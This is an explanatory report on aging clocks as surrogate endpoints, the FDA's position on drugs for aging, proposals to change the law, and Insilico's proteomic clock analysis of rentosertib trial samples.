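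A few months earlier, Johnson and Sinclair (2026) had searched the literature for *Turning back time* and found 41 human studies that used the newer methylation clocks. They conclude that a wide range of treatments, including drugs, supplements and psychological programs, can lower the clocks' readings. Johnson works for Tally Health, another seller of biological-age tests. Because so many unrelated treatments lower the readings, aging may be easier to influence than people thought, or the readings may change easily even when aging does not. The null results in the 51-study comparison make the first explanation less plausible.

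### Semaglutide and plasma exchange

Randomized trials with a placebo group can separate a drug's effect from improvement that would have happened anyway. The best known of those with clock results tested semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. In *Semaglutide slows epigenetic aging in people with HIV associated lipohypertrophy*, Corley, Dwaraka and colleagues (2026) analyzed blood from 45 people on the drug and 39 on placebo. All had HIV and excess deep abdominal fat, and methylation clocks tend to rate people in this group as older than they are. After 32 weeks, the semaglutide group's biological age relative to placebo was 3.1 years lower on PCGrimAge and 4.9 years lower on PhenoAge, and its pace of aging was about 9% slower on DunedinPACE.

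These numbers come from the same blood samples, but they can't all be amounts of aging in the ordinary sense. Someone who ages 9% more slowly for 32 weeks ages about three weeks less. PCGrimAge gave a difference of more than three years, about fifty times as much. The most likely explanation is that the drug made the blood resemble that of people with a lower risk of death.

The result also varied with the type of clock. Epocrates reported that the older clocks, trained on calendar age, mostly showed no significant change. Clocks designed to separate the causes of aging from its by-products showed no clear effect. The team decided on the clock analysis after the trial had finished (post hoc), so it is better at suggesting an effect than at confirming one. *Semaglutide may slow the pace of epigenetic aging*, a university press release reworked by Technology Networks, says larger and longer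 trials are needed to find out whether the changes lead to less disease or longer life.

A second semaglutide study, *Pilot study of epigenetic aging and treatment response* (2026), had different results. Over its 24 weeks (0.46 years), PCGrimAge rose by a median of 0.54 years, about as much as expected from the passage of time. DunedinPACE rose slightly on average but fell in 41.5% of participants, who lost more liver fat than the others. The authors read this as an early sign that the clock tracks who responds to the drug, but losing liver fat could equally be what changes the clock. Because the group average rose, the pilot is better evidence that semaglutide's effect on aging clocks is inconsistent than that the drug reverses aging.

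The other much-discussed trial tested plasma exchange, in which a machine removes the liquid part of a person's blood and replaces it with a protein solution. Fuentealba, Kiprov and colleagues (2025), in *Multi‐Omics Analysis Reveals Biomarkers That Contribute to Biological Age Rejuvenation*, assigned 42 healthy adults over 50 to one of three treatment schedules or a sham procedure. One group also received immunoglobulin, a mixture of antibodies from donors. In a preliminary analysis that pooled 35 methylation clocks, three sessions with immunoglobulin lowered biological age by 2.6 years compared with the sham group, and monthly sessions without it lowered biological age by 1.3 years.

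By the last blood sample, after five sessions, the pooled clocks no longer showed a significant difference between any treated group and the sham group. The people who had improved most at first rebounded most. The researchers suspected that the body compensates for repeated treatment. Measurement error would produce a similar pattern, because anyone whose middle reading happened to be too low would seem to improve and then relapse. The sham group had no such rebound, which supports a real effect that faded. Either way, a trial that stopped at the middle sample would have reported lasting rejuvenation, and rentosertib's trial lasted at most 12 weeks.

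Proteomic clocks had hardly appeared in drug trials. The nearest precedent for Insilico's analysis was a poster at a diabetes conference in June 2026, *Semaglutide Reduces Multi-Organ Proteomic-Based Biological Age Across Cohorts* (Dermit, Aguayo-Orozco and colleagues, 2026), which applied protein clocks for several organs to phase 3 trial data. Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, hosts the poster, and its authors include Goeminne, whose team had built clocks from UK Biobank proteins. Phase 3 trials are far larger than any in the methylation literature, so this could become the most informative clock analysis of any drug. But a conference poster leaves out much of what readers need to judge an analysis, such as how the researchers chose the clocks and handled missing samples.

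Exercise is sometimes cited as another precedent. *The Evolving Landscape of Clinical Aging Clocks*, a review from June 2026, says that regular aerobic exercise lowered predicted age on a protein clock. The data, described in *Data mining of human plasma proteins*, came from 47 people who either already trained or were inactive, and only 16 of them were older adults. Nobody assigned them to exercise, so people with lower predicted ages may have been more likely to train. The review also says that diet and surroundings change protein levels more easily than they change methylation. Protein clocks might therefore respond faster to a drug, but also to things unrelated to aging.

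### When a marker can stand in for an outcome

A clock can serve as a surrogate endpoint only if a drug's effect on its reading predicts the drug's effect on the outcome. Statisticians have two main ways to test this.

Ross Prentice proposed the stricter one in 1989. It has four parts. The drug must change the marker, the drug must change the outcome, and the marker must predict the outcome. Finally, once a patient's marker level is known, knowing whether they took the drug must add nothing to the prediction:

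risk of outcome, given marker and treatment = risk of outcome, given marker alone

As an example of the last part, suppose two groups of patients, one on a drug and one on placebo, both have a clock reading of 70 after treatment. If the clock is a perfect surrogate, both groups die at the same rate. If 3% of the drug group and 4% of the placebo group die each year, the drug has some benefit that the clock doesn't measure. If 5% of the drug group and 4% of the placebo group die each year, the drug does harm that the clock doesn't measure, and it would have looked like a success in a trial that measured only the clock.

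Smoking suggests that current clocks can miss much of what shortens life. Robinson and colleagues found that heavy smokers were 14 months older than never-smokers on the combined clock. At their conversion rate of six months of life per year of clock age, that is about seven months of life lost, whereas lifelong smokers die around ten years early. The comparison is rough, since the participants were middle-aged and many would later have quit, but the clock evidently misses most of the damage from smoking.

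Prentice's fourth condition is almost impossible to prove with real data, because it requires showing that no difference exists. In practice, researchers more often compare whole trials. They collect many randomized trials that measured both the marker and the outcome, and plot one point for each, with the drug's effect on the marker along the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome up the vertical. Then they fit a line:

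effect on outcome = a + b × effect on marker

If the marker is a good surrogate, the points lie close to the line and *a* is near zero, so a drug that doesn't change the marker doesn't change the outcome either. A new drug's effect on the marker can then be used to predict its effect on patients. R² measures how closely the points fit the line. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that the marker explains, from 0 to 1.

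LDL cholesterol became an accepted surrogate endpoint through evidence of this kind. In 2010 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants. Each fall of 1 mmol/L in LDL reduced major vascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, by about a fifth, and deaths from any cause by about a tenth. Bone density was accepted on similar evidence. Trials of osteoporosis drugs, typically with 5,000 to 10,000 women each, had shown that the drugs raised bone density and prevented fractures. A later analysis across these trials found that changes in hip density explained as much as 73% of the variation in how well the drugs prevented fractures. Smaller trials could rely on density scans only after decades of large trials that measured fractures directly.

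Even a marker with this much support can mislead when a drug works in a new way. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by about a quarter and raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by about 70%. A trial of about 15,000 patients was stopped ahead of schedule in 2006, with deaths more than 50% higher on the drug than in the comparison group. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which cholesterol readings could not show.

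The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials are the standard warning that a drug can improve a marker and still increase deaths. The investigators enrolled only patients whose extra heartbeats a drug had already suppressed, so every participant had already improved on the marker. Over an average of ten months, 63 of about 750 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of about 740 on placebo.

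Failures closer to aging tend to be less dramatic, in that a marker improves but the patients do not. MK-0773, an experimental drug for muscle loss in older women, increased lean body mass but had no effect on leg strength or walking speed. In November 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide had improved biological markers of Alzheimer's disease in two trials with a total of more than 3,800 patients but had not slowed the disease. In the HIV trial, epocrates reported, semaglutide was associated with slower aging on a methylation score for the brain. A prediction of the Alzheimer's results based on that score would have been wrong, although neither result refutes the other, because the patients were different and the score comes from blood.

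In August 2026, the plot of treatments' effects on aging clocks against their effects on health outcomes still had no points. The 51 studies that Sehgal and colleagues assembled provided effects on clocks, but the database had no matching effects on death or disease. Most such trials are too small to measure those effects. At the death rate in the UK Biobank, a trial the size of the semaglutide study in HIV would have less than one expected death in 32 weeks. Sehgal and colleagues also note that nobody has established how large a change in a methylation clock corresponds to a benefit for patients.

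Semaglutide may provide the first data point for comparing a drug's effect on a clock with its effect on health, since Novo Nordisk has run outcome trials with thousands of patients and its poster drew on phase 3 data. But one drug can't establish a relationship between the two, and semaglutide also causes weight loss, which could separately lower both the clock reading and the risk of heart disease. No one had yet shown, for any clock, that a drug's effect on the reading predicts how much longer or healthier the people taking it would live.

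## 2015 to July 2026: why no regulator approves a drug for aging

Companies can't use a clock reading to prove that a drug works, so they need another measurement that regulators will accept. For aging, companies and regulators haven't agreed on one. US law doesn't limit the FDA to approving drugs for diseases, although people in the field often blame such a limit for the lack of an approved aging drug.

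### What the law requires

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a drug if its maker intends it to treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or any function of the body. A pill meant to slow aging fits the second description. Before approving it, the FDA needs proof of safety and "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that the drug has the effect its label claims, which need not be an effect on a disease.

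The limit comes from the FDA's labeling rule for prescription drugs. A label must name a "recognized disease or condition" that the drug treats, prevents or diagnoses, or a symptom or manifestation of one. "Condition" includes things that aren't diseases. The FDA has approved pills to prevent pregnancy, botulinum toxin for frown lines, and estrogen for the hot flashes of menopause, which is a normal part of getting older.

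So the rule doesn't clearly forbid an aging indication, but the FDA has discretion over what it recognizes. In its client alert *The Eyes Have It*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff says the agency has long held that aging by itself is not a disease that can be a drug indication. Because this is the FDA's reading of its own rule, the agency could probably change it without an act of Congress.

A change of interpretation wouldn't get a drug approved, though, because a label can claim that a drug slows aging only if the company's trials measured aging. In *The TAME Metformin Study* (2016), a one-page appeal, supporters of a trial of the diabetes drug metformin compared aging to high blood pressure. They hoped the FDA would come to accept the processes behind aging as indications, as it had with high blood pressure. But blood pressure is a validated surrogate for strokes, and aging has no validated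 surrogate yet.

A company could also avoid the question of whether aging is a condition by asking for a label saying that its drug lowers the risk of heart disease, cancer and dementia in people over 65. The FDA already recognizes each of those diseases, so it would only have to decide whether the evidence was good enough. The metformin trial uses much the same idea.

### TAME, a trial still waiting to start

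Nir Barzilai of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine and his colleagues took their plan for TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin) to the FDA on June 24, 2015. Doctors had prescribed metformin for about 60 years, it cost a few cents a dose, and its side effects were generally mild. Check Hayden (2015) reported in *Anti-ageing pill pushed as bona fide drug* that the team wanted to enroll 3,000 people aged 70 to 80 without type 2 diabetes who had, or were at risk of, cancer, heart disease or cognitive impairment. Half would take metformin and half a placebo for five to seven years. The researchers would count deaths and new cases of diabetes and the other three conditions.

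The plan has changed little since. The American Federation for Aging Research, the nonprofit that manages the trial, lists 14 sites, more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and a length of six years on its official page, *The TAME Trial*. It also hopes the FDA will approve aging as an indication. *Challenges in developing Geroscience trials*, a 2023 review, makes the more modest claim that TAME could lead to an indication for aging "or at least multimorbidity", meaning two or more chronic diseases at once.

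Combining several diseases in one endpoint makes the trial affordable. A standard formula gives the number of events, such as deaths or new diagnoses, that a trial with two equal groups needs:

events needed ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln hazard ratio)²

The hazard ratio is the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. The two constants are set for a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a drug that lowers the rate by a fifth, the hazard ratio is 0.8 and the trial needs about 630 events. Three thousand people followed for six years give 18,000 person-years. If 1.5% of them died each year, there would be only 270 deaths. If 3.5% a year died or developed one of the diseases, there would be 630 events. These rates are invented to illustrate why a trial of this size can't count deaths alone.

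However, a composite endpoint can improve for a reason that has little to do with aging. Suppose 100 people on placebo have an event, 50 with heart disease, 30 with cancer and 20 with cognitive decline. A drug that halved heart disease and did nothing else would cut the total to 75, and the trial would probably succeed. The investigators could analyze each disease separately, but the results would be less certain because each analysis would include fewer events.

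The FDA seems to have had such doubts. Barzilai said of the 2015 meeting that the agency was "not yet convinced" the design could establish an anti-aging effect. It did see value in a drug that improved quality of life and survival, whatever its indication, and did not oppose a trial. His account comes from a *Science* passage that a reader quoted under Fight Aging!'s *Nir Barzilai and the Proposed Metformin Trial* (2015).

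Later accounts made this sound like more of a commitment. According to Fight Aging!'s *The TAME Trial for Metformin Remains Only Partially Funded*, the FDA "agreed with the TAME trial design", so anyone with enough money could now copy it. The essay *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5* treats the composite as an endpoint on which the FDA will approve drugs, though its author warns that later officials may not feel bound by what their predecessors accepted. Allowing a trial to proceed does not commit the FDA to approving the drug if the trial succeeds. According to the same essay, some officials wanted the trial to stop early if metformin clearly lowered the risk of any one disease. Stopping early would have got a useful drug to some patients sooner, but left open whether metformin delayed the other diseases.

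TAME has not tested the point because it ran short of money. Barzilai estimated the cost at $50 million in 2015, and Michigan Public's *A cheap drug may slow down aging* (2024) put it at $45 million to $70 million, of which the US National Institute on Aging had set aside about $5 million. Metformin is generic, so no company stands to profit from a good result. At the end of 2022, Barzilai described the trial as fully funded. Weeks later, the *Financial Times* reported that he had $22 million, and a representative of Hevolution, the Saudi-backed foundation that was supposed to supply much of the rest, said it had not yet decided on any specific projects. In August 2026, the trial's official page still carried an appeal for "visionary donors", and a review published that month, *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways*, described TAME as planned.

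The lack of profit explains why drug companies stayed away, but not why philanthropists haven't covered the cost. Doubts about metformin probably also played a part. The drug did not extend the lives of mice in the National Institute on Aging's Interventions Testing Program, which tests candidate drugs at three laboratories. A British study had suggested that diabetics on metformin outlived people without diabetes, but a later Danish study did not find this. Barzilai replies that both studies were observational and flawed. He also says that metformin helps mainly in later life, and that a new analysis of the mouse data supports this.

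Some skeptics wanted the trial to go ahead anyway, for the regulatory precedent. Aubrey de Grey, a prominent advocate of repairing the damage of aging, called it "a genuinely good use of 75 million dollars" despite his limited hopes for metformin. But a failed trial would set less of a precedent than this argument suggests. It would show other companies how to run one, but the FDA would have no application to rule on, and what the label could say would still be unsettled.

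A drug still under patent would solve the money problem. In *Nir Barzilai*, an undated interview with Lifespan.io, Barzilai said that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, was now handling TAME. He also said that Eli Lilly would run a similar trial of its GLP-1 drug, in the same class as semaglutide, and probably needed only 2,000 people. This is his account of another company's plans, and he said talks with the FDA were still going on. He thought the FDA was "very determined to see if it affects diseases", which suggests that its position had changed little since 2015.

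### What FDA officials said in May 2026

The FDA publicly explained its position on May 27, 2026, at a meeting on drugs for aging, though the meeting set no policy. The Reagan-Udall Foundation for the FDA, a nonprofit that Congress created to support the agency's work, hosted the meeting. ARPA-H and the XPRIZE Foundation, which both fund tests of treatments for aging, paid for it.

Steven Kozlowski, the FDA's chief scientist, said that no treatment was approved for an aging indication and that no aging biomarker was a validated or "reasonably likely" surrogate endpoint, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's summary *Affecting the Aging Trajectory*, published in July 2026. Aging clocks therefore had not met even the lower standard, "reasonably likely," which is the one for accelerated approval.

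Kozlowski saw a use for molecular markers in exploratory research, but thought measures such as mobility, strength, cognition and frailty were closer to what matters to patients. Justin Penzenstadler, who works in the FDA's drug center, said measures of how people feel, function or survive also need "much less validation". Being able to climb the stairs again is itself a benefit to a patient, but a company whose drug lowers a clock reading still has to show that the lower reading does the patient any good.

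Officials repeatedly asked companies to bring them a specific drug, a defined group of patients, a proposed endpoint and focused questions. But many companies won't pay to develop such a proposal until they know which endpoint the FDA would accept. Speakers from the drug industry asked which indication to pursue, how to justify long-term safety in people who are not yet ill, and how to choose a dose when the outcome may take years to appear. Evan Mills of Olink, whose protein test produced the UK Biobank data behind several aging clocks, asked whether the FDA might one day accept the output of algorithms that combine many markers. He also wanted the government to do more to help develop biomarkers that could win approval.

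Safety would also matter more than it does for most drugs. Sandra Kweder, a former FDA official, said that "well-tolerated" may be good enough for some drugs that treat a disease, but not for one that generally healthy people might take for years.

Participants at the meeting did not need to settle whether aging is a disease. David Allison of Baylor College of Medicine said that calling it one is a social judgment rather than a scientific claim, and James Appleby of the Gerontological Society of America called aging a blessing and not a disease. The harder disagreement was over what a trial should measure. Even in XPRIZE's competition for aging treatments, many of the advisers, judges and contestants who answered a preliminary survey opposed using an epigenetic clock as a single biomarker.

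### The routes open now

A company can already take several routes through the FDA, but none leads to an aging indication. The table follows the Reagan-Udall Foundation's list.

| Route | What a company can get from it | What the FDA looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings about a product | Advice on patients, dose, trial design and endpoints | A real drug candidate and focused questions |
| Biomarker qualification | Acceptance of a marker for one stated use | A reliable test, and evidence that suits the use |
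| Outcome-assessment qualification | Acceptance of a test of function, such as walking or memory | Proof that the test is reliable and matters to the intended patients |
| Exploratory biomarkers in a trial | Clues about how the drug works and which dose to use | No prior validation for regulatory decisions |
| Disease-first development | Approval for a recognized disease or syndrome | An accepted endpoint and benefits that outweigh the risks |
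| Accelerated approval in a narrower condition | Earlier approval based on a surrogate | A serious condition, a well-supported surrogate and a plan to confirm the benefit |

Companies can already add an aging clock to a trial as an exploratory biomarker without the FDA accepting its reading as evidence of benefit. Biomarker qualification requires more evidence, and how much more depends on the use. A clock might qualify for choosing trial participants long before it qualified as a surrogate endpoint.

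Kuo and colleagues found that each extra year on their mortality clock was associated with a death rate about 10% higher. People seven years "older" than their calendar age would therefore die at roughly twice the usual rate (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). A trial that enrolled only such people would need about half as many participants to record the same number of deaths. To accept the clock for selecting participants, the FDA would need evidence that it predicts death, and the cohort studies provide much of this evidence. The FDA would not need evidence that lowering the reading makes people live longer. However, the trial would provide less information about people with ordinary readings.

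The second kind of qualification covers tests of how patients feel or function. A team from Stanford and the Buck Institute, funded by ARPA-H's PROSPR program, had begun the qualification process for a test of intrinsic capacity, which combines a person's movement, cognition, senses, mood and vitality. A separate group of experts that ARPA-H convened concluded that intrinsic capacity was not ready to serve as a validated surrogate or a universal primary endpoint, and preferred to start with separate measures for each part.

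The FDA has already used accelerated approval for one disease of old age, Alzheimer's. It approved lecanemab because the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and later granted full approval after a trial showed that the drug slowed decline. It had approved an earlier amyloid drug, aducanumab, by the same route on much more disputed evidence. Both drugs were aimed at a serious disease with a marker in the affected organ. A company with a general aging drug would first have to choose a condition of that kind, and the Reagan-Udall summary describes accelerated approval as "not yet an established route" for drugs that target aging.

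Penzenstadler suggested that companies make more use of ICH E19, an international guideline that lets them collect less safety data in trials of drugs whose risks are already well known. This could make a trial of metformin or a GLP-1 drug cheaper, but it would do little for a new molecule such as rentosertib.

### Companies that start with a disease

Most companies in the field first seek approval for a recognized disease and hope to show wider effects on aging later. Insilico followed this pattern by choosing IPF. *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5* lists Rubedo Life Sciences as working on IPF and age-related dermatitis, Cyclarity Therapeutics on atherosclerosis, and UNITY Biotechnology on eye diseases in which senescent cells play a part.

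Life Biosciences' gene therapy, ER-100, is perhaps the most ambitious treatment. It aims to make eye cells behave like younger cells by partially "reprogramming" them, which changes how their genes are regulated without changing the genes themselves. The FDA has allowed the company to begin a phase 1 trial in people with glaucoma or a sudden loss of blood flow to the optic nerve. A virus carries the treatment into one eye, and a drug switches it on and off. The trial will mainly measure safety, along with immune reactions and vision.

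ArentFox Schiff's lawyers take this as a sign that the FDA is open to rejuvenation research when a company ties it to a defined disease and tightly controls the treatment. That seems fair, but the FDA can allow a trial to start without judging whether the treatment works. Even complete success would provide no evidence about aging outside the eye. The trial is acceptable because the treated area is small and the treatment can be switched off, but those limits also make it a poor test of a treatment for the whole body.

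Choosing a condition doesn't guarantee a usable endpoint, either. Joan Mannick of Altos Labs told the May meeting about low-dose mTOR inhibitors, drugs related to rapamycin, which researchers first tried for improving immunity in older adults. Early studies found better responses to flu vaccine and fewer respiratory infections. A later trial failed, which Mannick attributed partly to its endpoint. The trial counted respiratory symptoms whether or not a laboratory had confirmed an infection. Older people cough for many reasons, so including symptoms not caused by infection could have hidden a real effect. The drugs may also not have worked well enough.

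Cambrian Bio, also funded through PROSPR, is developing a drug that blocks only part of the mTOR system. Cambrian's James Peyer described using the FDA's existing rules for obesity drugs as a "metabolic shortcut" to prevention. Obesity suits this plan because the FDA already approves drugs for it, many people who have it are otherwise well, and it raises the risk of several diseases.

Approval for one disease can also bring a drug to people who don't have that disease, because US doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, though the company may not promote it for them. Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for treatments for aging, claims that companies "quietly plan" for this. Healthy people could then get the drug without anyone having to find out whether it helped them. That would be a worrying way to begin treating aging with a drug like rentosertib, because liver toxicity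 was among the main reasons patients stopped taking it.

### Is the incentive too small?

Eric Morgen, a co-founder of BioAge Labs, accepts that companies have to start with diseases but thinks this makes drugs for aging a bad investment. He told the May meeting that clinical development for aging is "under-incentivized dramatically relative to the potential". BioAge develops such drugs, so it has a stake in the question. A drug that delayed many diseases would be worth far more than a drug for one of them, but a company would have to win approval for each disease in turn, and its patents would expire before it finished. The alternative is a large trial to test whether people stay well over years of taking the drug, but most companies can't afford one.

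A drug's patent can expire only a few years after the drug is approved for prevention. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and a company can recover some of the time it loses to testing and review, but the extension can't bring protection after approval to more than 14 years. Suppose, as a rough example, that a company wins its first approval ten years after filing and gets the full 14. If it then takes nine years to plan and run a six-year prevention trial and win approval for that use, it has five years left to sell the drug for prevention before generic versions arrive.

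Still, companies have expanded the approved uses of some drugs one disease at a time. SGLT2 inhibitors started as diabetes drugs and later won approval for heart failure and chronic kidney disease. Semaglutide was approved for diabetes, then for weight loss, then for preventing heart attacks. Both have been very profitable, which suggests that the existing system can reward a drug with broad effects, at least if the first disease is common and the company is rich. IPF is rare, and a small company that starts there has more trouble paying for the next trials, so Morgen's argument is stronger for Insilico than for Novo Nordisk.

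### Proposals to change the law

The Kitalys Institute, a nonprofit led by the former FDA official Alexander Fleming, has drafted a law for treatments that address or prevent two or more age-related or chronic diseases. Companies could sell such a treatment under provisional approval while they collected more evidence, and the standard of proof would rise in steps. Companies would earn money earlier, which would address Morgen's complaint. But the drug would be sold to fairly healthy people before anyone knew whether it worked, so Kweder's point about safety is especially relevant. Once people can buy the drug, fewer of them will agree to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, so the missing evidence could become harder to collect.

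The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, an advocacy group, has asked Congress for a narrower change. The first version of its proposal, *The Multi-Disease Therapeutic Designation* (June 2026), would apply to drugs that target biological mechanisms shared by at least two serious age-related diseases and have early clinical evidence. Companies would get intensive FDA advice from phase 1 onward, could submit their applications in parts, and would deal with one review team instead of a separate division for each disease. The FDA would have 18 months to publish draft guidance on trials that aim to prevent several diseases. The standard for approval would stay the same.

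IPF is on that version's list of age-related diseases. If Insilico pursued a second listed disease, such as chronic kidney disease, rentosertib could plausibly qualify, given its results in animals with kidney fibrosis. A month later the Alliance published a revised version, *The Multi-Disease Prevention Designation*, that covers only programs to prevent diseases or reduce their risk, so treating people who already have IPF would not count. The revised version also states that it does not create a "healthspan" or "aging" indication. A company would typically run one trial of five to seven years in older people with several chronic conditions, with an endpoint combining heart, kidney and cognitive outcomes.

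The Alliance argues that the designation would not lower standards, because companies would still need substantial evidence for each indication. It also anticipates the objection that companies would invent links between diseases in order to qualify, and replies that the FDA could refuse them. It adds that one shared protocol would save the agency work, because officials now negotiate over each disease separately.

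The first reply is less convincing in the revised version, where the Alliance proposes that companies could use intrinsic-capacity scores from PROSPR as surrogate endpoints instead of running trials that take decades. ARPA-H's own experts had just concluded that intrinsic capacity was not ready for this use. The Alliance says any such score would have to meet the FDA's usual standards, but companies could already use a score that did. Better coordination under the designation could save a company time and money, but it would not solve the hardest part of the problem, which is the missing evidence that a measure predicts longer or healthier life.

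Both versions are intended for the next renewal of the law under which drug companies pay fees to the FDA. The agency and the industry finished their negotiations on May 15, 2026, and Congress has to pass the renewal by September 30, 2027. The Alliance hoped that committees would add the designation to the bill, as Congress did in 2012 with the breakthrough therapy designation for promising drugs. It also suggested that the FDA could make some of the changes itself, through guidance or new review teams.

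### The dog drugs

Advocates of reform often point out that another part of the FDA is already considering drugs to lengthen dogs' lives. Loyal, a veterinary drug company, is developing one for large breeds, which tend to die young, and another for older dogs of most sizes. Loyal announced in 2023 that the FDA's Center for Veterinary Medicine had accepted that there was a "reasonable expectation" the first drug would work, and announced the same for the second in 2025.

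That phrase comes from a pathway called expanded conditional approval. To start selling a drug, a company has to prove that the drug is safe and that it can be manufactured consistently, but needs to show only a reasonable expectation of effectiveness. The company then has up to five years to fully prove effectiveness. Congress limited the pathway to drugs for a serious condition or an unmet need, where a full effectiveness study would be especially difficult. In July 2026 the Alliance still described Loyal as a clinical-stage company using the pathway.

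The Alliance argues that if the FDA can run such a pathway for dogs, it can run one for people. The dog drugs do show that FDA scientists are willing to consider longer life a benefit in itself. But they are a poor legal precedent because human drugs have no equivalent pathway, and even accelerated approval requires substantial evidence of an effect on the surrogate. Loyal can also count deaths among old dogs within a few years, while a similar trial in healthy 65-year-olds would take much longer. And if a conditionally approved drug turns out not to work, that is easier to accept in dogs than in millions of people.

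### The WHO code, Europe and China

The World Health Organization included a code for "old age" in a draft of the eleventh edition of its International Classification of Diseases, which countries use to record illness and causes of death. Critics objected that doctors might use the code to dismiss treatable illness in older patients, and the WHO replaced it with "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity". The new code is in the chapter for symptoms and clinical findings, so the WHO has not classified aging as a disease.

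John Beard of Columbia University, who presented the case for intrinsic capacity at the May meeting, cited the code as a sign that the idea was gaining acceptance. He acknowledged that trials still need practical and sensitive ways to measure intrinsic capacity. The code could help a company argue that a decline in intrinsic capacity is a "recognized condition" under the FDA's labeling rule. Fight Aging! claims that regulators largely rely on the WHO's list to decide what counts as a disease, but the US labeling rule doesn't mention the list. A code for billing or statistics also provides no evidence that a drug works.

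European law also leaves room for a drug for aging. It defines a medicine as a product for treating or preventing disease, or one that restores, corrects or modifies the body's functions through pharmacological, immunological or metabolic action. European regulators have mostly addressed age by trying to get older patients into ordinary trials. *Recognizing Degenerative Aging as a Treatable Medical Condition*, from 2017, traces this effort from a 1993 guideline, meant for the EU, the US and Japan to adopt, to the European Medicines Agency's geriatric medicines strategy of 2011. In 2018 the agency also published a paper on measuring frailty, but as a way to describe trial participants, not to judge whether a drug had made them less frail.

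The Alliance cites PRIME, a European scheme that gives companies early advice, as a sign that European regulators are engaging with drugs that prevent several diseases. PRIME is for promising medicines that address an unmet medical need in any disease. A company with a drug for aging could apply, but it would face the same question about endpoints as in the US.

China matters more for rentosertib because Insilico ran the drug's phase 2a trial there. Chinese law defines drugs as substances that prevent, treat or diagnose human disease and purposefully regulate the body's functions, and it requires each to have a stated indication or use. This definition emphasizes disease more than the American one does. The difference matters little for rentosertib for now, because the patients in the trial had IPF and the Chinese regulator can judge the drug on lung function without taking a position on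 aging.

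## September 2026: six clocks applied to 42 patients

On September 7, 2026, *Nature Biotechnology* published Insilico's analysis, which used aging clocks as exploratory biomarkers in a disease trial, a use regulators already allow. The researchers used existing blood samples from the phase 2a trial in China, whose main results Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) had reported in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*.

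### Patients and samples

The analysis covered 42 of the trial's 71 patients. Three of the four groups had 11 patients each and the other had nine. Their average age was 67, according to *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows* (Öz, 2026). To be included, patients had to complete the trial, provide their exact age and agree in writing to large-scale molecular measurements, according to the paper's published *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and Zhavoronkov's replies. An earlier draft said that the analysis left out people with serious side effects, a description Zhavoronkov later called imprecise and corrected.

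The first condition could still bias the result. Sixteen of the 71 patients stopped treatment early, according to The Rundown's *Insilico's AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients* (2026). If all 16 left the trial, 55 completed it, and 13 of those withheld consent or gave no exact age. Analyzing only finishers can undo the balance that random assignment creates. The drug groups lost patients who could not tolerate rentosertib, and the placebo group lost patients for other reasons. Comparing each patient with their own first sample doesn't remove this bias if the patients who left had blood that was changing for the worse.

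The samples were serum, the liquid that remains after blood clots, from the start of treatment and weeks 2, 4 and 12. The researchers measured 2,841 proteins with Olink Explore 3072, a panel that uses pairs of antibodies carrying DNA tags. When both antibodies attach to the same protein, the tags join and a machine can count them. The counts give a relative level, not a concentration, so you can't simply use a clock trained on one kind of protein test with readings from another. The researchers could apply clocks built from UK Biobank data because the UK Biobank used the same panel.

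The trial protocol fixed the sampling weeks in advance, but it can't have named all the clocks, because the trial began in mid-2023 and Zhavoronkov told the referees that the clocks all dated from 2024 or 2025 or were still under review. Researchers who choose clocks afterwards can report only those with favorable results. Zhavoronkov said the team had included as many as it could, whatever their performance, and that it would have been dishonest to show only those that behaved as expected. That is a good safeguard, but outsiders have to trust that the team followed it.

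### The six clocks

*AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial* (O'Sullivan, 2026) lists the six clocks as ipfP3GPT, ProtAge, PAC, PAOPAC and two versions of OrganAge. *An AI-developed drug appeared to make patients biologically younger* (TechSpot, 2026) counts four chronological clocks and two mortality clocks. PAC and one version of OrganAge predict mortality, so PAOPAC is a chronological clock.

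| Clock | Who built it | What it was trained to predict |
|---|---|---|
| ipfP3GPT | Insilico | Calendar age |
| ProtAge | Argentieri and colleagues | Calendar age |
| OrganAge, chronological version | Goeminne and colleagues | Calendar age |
| PAOPAC | A separate academic project | Calendar age |
| OrganAge, mortality version | Goeminne and colleagues | Risk of death |
| PAC | Kuo and colleagues | Risk of death |

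ProtAge is the 204-protein clock that also worked when tested in China and Finland, and PAC combines 128 proteins with calendar age. For OrganAge, Goeminne and colleagues used data from about 45,000 UK Biobank participants. They assigned a protein to an organ if its gene was at least four times as active there as in any other organ, according to the review *Genomic Perspective on Heterogeneity of Organs and Body Aging*. This method can pick the wrong organ because gene activity doesn't always match the amount of protein. The preprint *Proteome-aware organ proxy aging clocks* describes PAOPAC as an attempt to fix this with direct data on the proteins in each organ.

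Insilico's own clock came out of its fibrosis research. The company trained it on 55,319 UK Biobank profiles, according to a news item from the journal Aging. AJMC reported that in the oldest group, the clock's average error was 4.08 years and it underestimated age by about 4.07 years. Nearly all its errors in that group were therefore underestimates. The team also ran it on 84 samples from COVID-19 patients, because severe cases can scar the lungs. On the clock, those with severe disease were 2.77 years older than healthy people. The same project used the name "ipf-P3GPT" for a separate model of gene activity, which can cause confusion. The referees call the clock "the Galkin clock" and describe it as tailored to fibrosis.

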